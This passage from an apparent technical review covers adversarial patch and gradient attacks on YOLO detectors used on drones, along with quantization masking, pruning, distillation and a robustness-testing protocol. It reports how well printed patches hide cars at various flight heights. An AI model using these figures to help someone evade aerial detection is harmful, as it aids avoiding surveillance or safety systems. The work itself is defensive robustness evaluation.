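ARMOR's training works on a small network, at least against this patch. But this was a transfer test, in which the attacker computed the patch on a much larger detector of a different design. The same patch lowered a fine-tuned YOLOv3 from 0.96 to 0.36, but this doesn't show that YOLOv11n is more robust, because nobody in the study computed a patch on YOLOv11n itself. The study also didn't test a random patch for comparison, so part of the fall from 0.66 to 0.55 may come from covering the roof.

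The ARMOR version may also miss more unpatched cars than the fine-tuned version, which the average doesn't show. If the scores were normally distributed with the reported spread, the ARMOR version would miss about 20% of unpatched cars at a threshold of 0.5, and the fine-tuned version about 7%. With the patch, the ARMOR version would miss 8% and the fine-tuned version 37%.

White-box attacks on real-time detectors do far more damage. Dai et al. attacked undefended YOLO detectors on overhead images with a budget of 6. The table gives the detectors' mAP, and the last column shows mAP under the strongest of several ten-step attacks.

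| Detector | Dataset | Clean | One-step attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4 | NWPU VHR-10 | 89.5% | 68.0% | 0.8% |
| YOLOv5s (small) | NWPU VHR-10 | 90.4% | 58.3% | 6.6% |
| YOLOv4 | DIOR | 71.7% | 43.5% | 1.9% |
| YOLOv5m (medium) | DIOR | 73.1% | 46.1% | 2.8% |
| YOLOv5l (large) | DIOR | 73.9% | 48.7% | 3.1% |

Testing with only the one-step attack would suggest that these detectors keep most of their accuracy. Dai et al. conclude that a more complex YOLOv5 is no harder to attack. Results for the medium and large versions support this, but the small version was trained on a different dataset, so its results can't be compared with theirs.

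*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) seems to contradict this, finding that larger YOLOv8 models take more steps and more visible changes to fool. Both results can be true. A budget of 6 may break every undefended YOLO, which would hide any difference in the smallest change needed to fool each one. A developer comparing model sizes should therefore test several smaller budgets, such as 1, 2 and 4.

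How different model sizes compare can also depend on the attack. *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (2025) computed patches on three sizes of YOLOv5. Randomly varying the whole training image made the attack more successful against the medium version but less successful against the two smaller ones.

### Printed patches at different heights

Drones change height during a flight, and a printed patch may work at only some heights. In 2022, *Adversarial Patch Attack on Multi-Scale Object Detection for UAV Remote Sensing Images* tested this with a small commercial drone at 25 to 120 metres. In edited images, with a threshold of 0.5, its patch hid 93% of objects from one detector and 60% from another. Random patches hid less than 2%, so the effect came almost entirely from the computed pattern.

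Printed patches were weaker, especially from high up. Overall, they hid 43% of objects from YOLOv3 and 30% from YOLOv5, assuming the published 0.43 and 0.30 are fractions, although the table labels them as percentages. These shares fell from 73% and 50% at 45 to 60 metres to 12% and zero at 105 to 120 metres. This drop did not appear in the edited images, where the patch still hid more than 80% of objects from both detectors at the greatest heights.

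*EVD4UAV* (2024) likewise found that three representative patch attacks did not work consistently across heights. Flying higher may therefore offer some protection against printed patches, though the cars also appear smaller. Reducing the input resolution probably has a similar effect, since it also leaves fewer pixels for both the patch and the car.

### Why rounding can look like a defence

Quantization from FP32 to INT8 rounds the network's weights and features to multiples of a step size. Like the rounding in JPEG compression, this leaves PGD without a usable gradient, an effect called gradient masking. Harmful changes to the image still exist, but the attack can't find them. Suppose many small pixel changes together raise a feature from 1.30 to 2.20. With a step of 0.05, rounding alters each value by at most 0.025, so nearly all of the increase remains.

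The clearest evidence on quantization comes from classifiers. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, found that quantization gives no robust protection and causes severe gradient masking. Attacks also transferred poorly between the networks they tested, so a tester who computes an attack on the full-precision (FP32) version and replays it on the quantized one may underestimate the danger.

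*Defensive Quantization* (2019) shows how to recognise masking. One classifier with 2-bit features kept 71.0% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 61.6% under a black-box attack, which was computed without access to the classifier. The white-box attack must have failed, because it did less damage than the black-box one. The paper attributes this mainly to tanh, a function in the network that flattens large values, rather than to the rounding. When tanh was replaced with another function, accuracy was 48.9% under the white-box attack and 59.4% under the black-box attack, and quantization slightly reduced robustness. The effect on a typical onboard detector may be smaller, because two bits allow only four values while INT8 allows 256.

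Quantization can also make a network less reliable even without an attacker. *Recti-Q* (2026) reports that quantized classifiers can get worse at handling natural disturbances while keeping high clean accuracy. In *Lightweight Image Classification of Raptor Species for Edge Devices* (2026), converting a bird classifier from FP16 to INT8 saved 0.8 ms per image but lowered its score from 0.927 to 0.848. Training it with simulated rounding recovered about half the loss but made it slower than the FP16 version. Similar losses could push cars below the detection threshold if they score only slightly above it under attack, as with ARMOR.

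*Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (2025) studies quantized object detectors on degraded images, and *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) proposes a patch defence for quantized networks. The classifier results are a reason to test a quantized detector carefully, but they don't predict how much accuracy it will lose.

### Pruning and distillation

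Pruning removes weights that seem to matter little, and more training usually follows. It may reduce running time less than it reduces the network's size. In the speed-sign study, a YOLOv5n pruned to 0.70 million parameters ran only 7% faster with FP16. The extra training can also reduce robustness. Li, Chen and Hu found that a high learning rate can erase most of a robust backbone's advantage. A developer who prunes a hardened detector should continue training on attacked images at a low learning rate.

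Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. If the student sees only clean images, it has no direct reason to learn how the teacher handles attacked ones. One remedy is to attack the student during training and compare its output with the teacher's output for the clean image:

$$L = L_{\text{det}}\big(f_S(x+\delta),y\big)+\lambda\,\big\|f_S(x+\delta)-f_T(x)\big\|_2^2$$

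Here $f_S$ is the student, $f_T$ the teacher, δ the attack on the student, and λ the weight on imitation. The formula assumes that the student and teacher produce outputs of the same shape. If the teacher gives a car a confidence of 0.9 and the attacked student gives it 0.3, the second term pushes the student's confidence towards 0.9. Only the student runs on the drone, so the teacher adds no time per frame. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Self-Knowledge Distillation* (2021) applies a related idea to detectors, using the network as its own teacher.

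### Testing the version that flies

Compression changes the network, so the developer has to repeat the robustness test on the final version. The software that runs on the drone usually provides no gradients, which makes a single attack unreliable. It is safer to run three:

1. **An attack computed on the FP32 version.** The tester runs the attacked images through the compressed detector. This is easy but may transfer poorly.
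2. **An attack through the rounding.** The tester builds a copy that rounds as the drone's software does and approximates the gradients in the same way as for JPEG compression. The gradients themselves should use 32-bit numbers, because very small values become zero in FP16. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) offers attacks designed for such networks.
3. **An attack without gradients.** The tester makes random changes to a patch, runs the real onboard software and keeps the changes that lower the detector's confidence. This is slow but can't fail because of masked gradients.

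The developer should judge the detector by the lowest of the three results, measured at the drone's own input resolution and detection threshold. If INT8 does much worse than FP16, the developer should install the FP16 version, which for the fruit detector was almost as fast as INT8.
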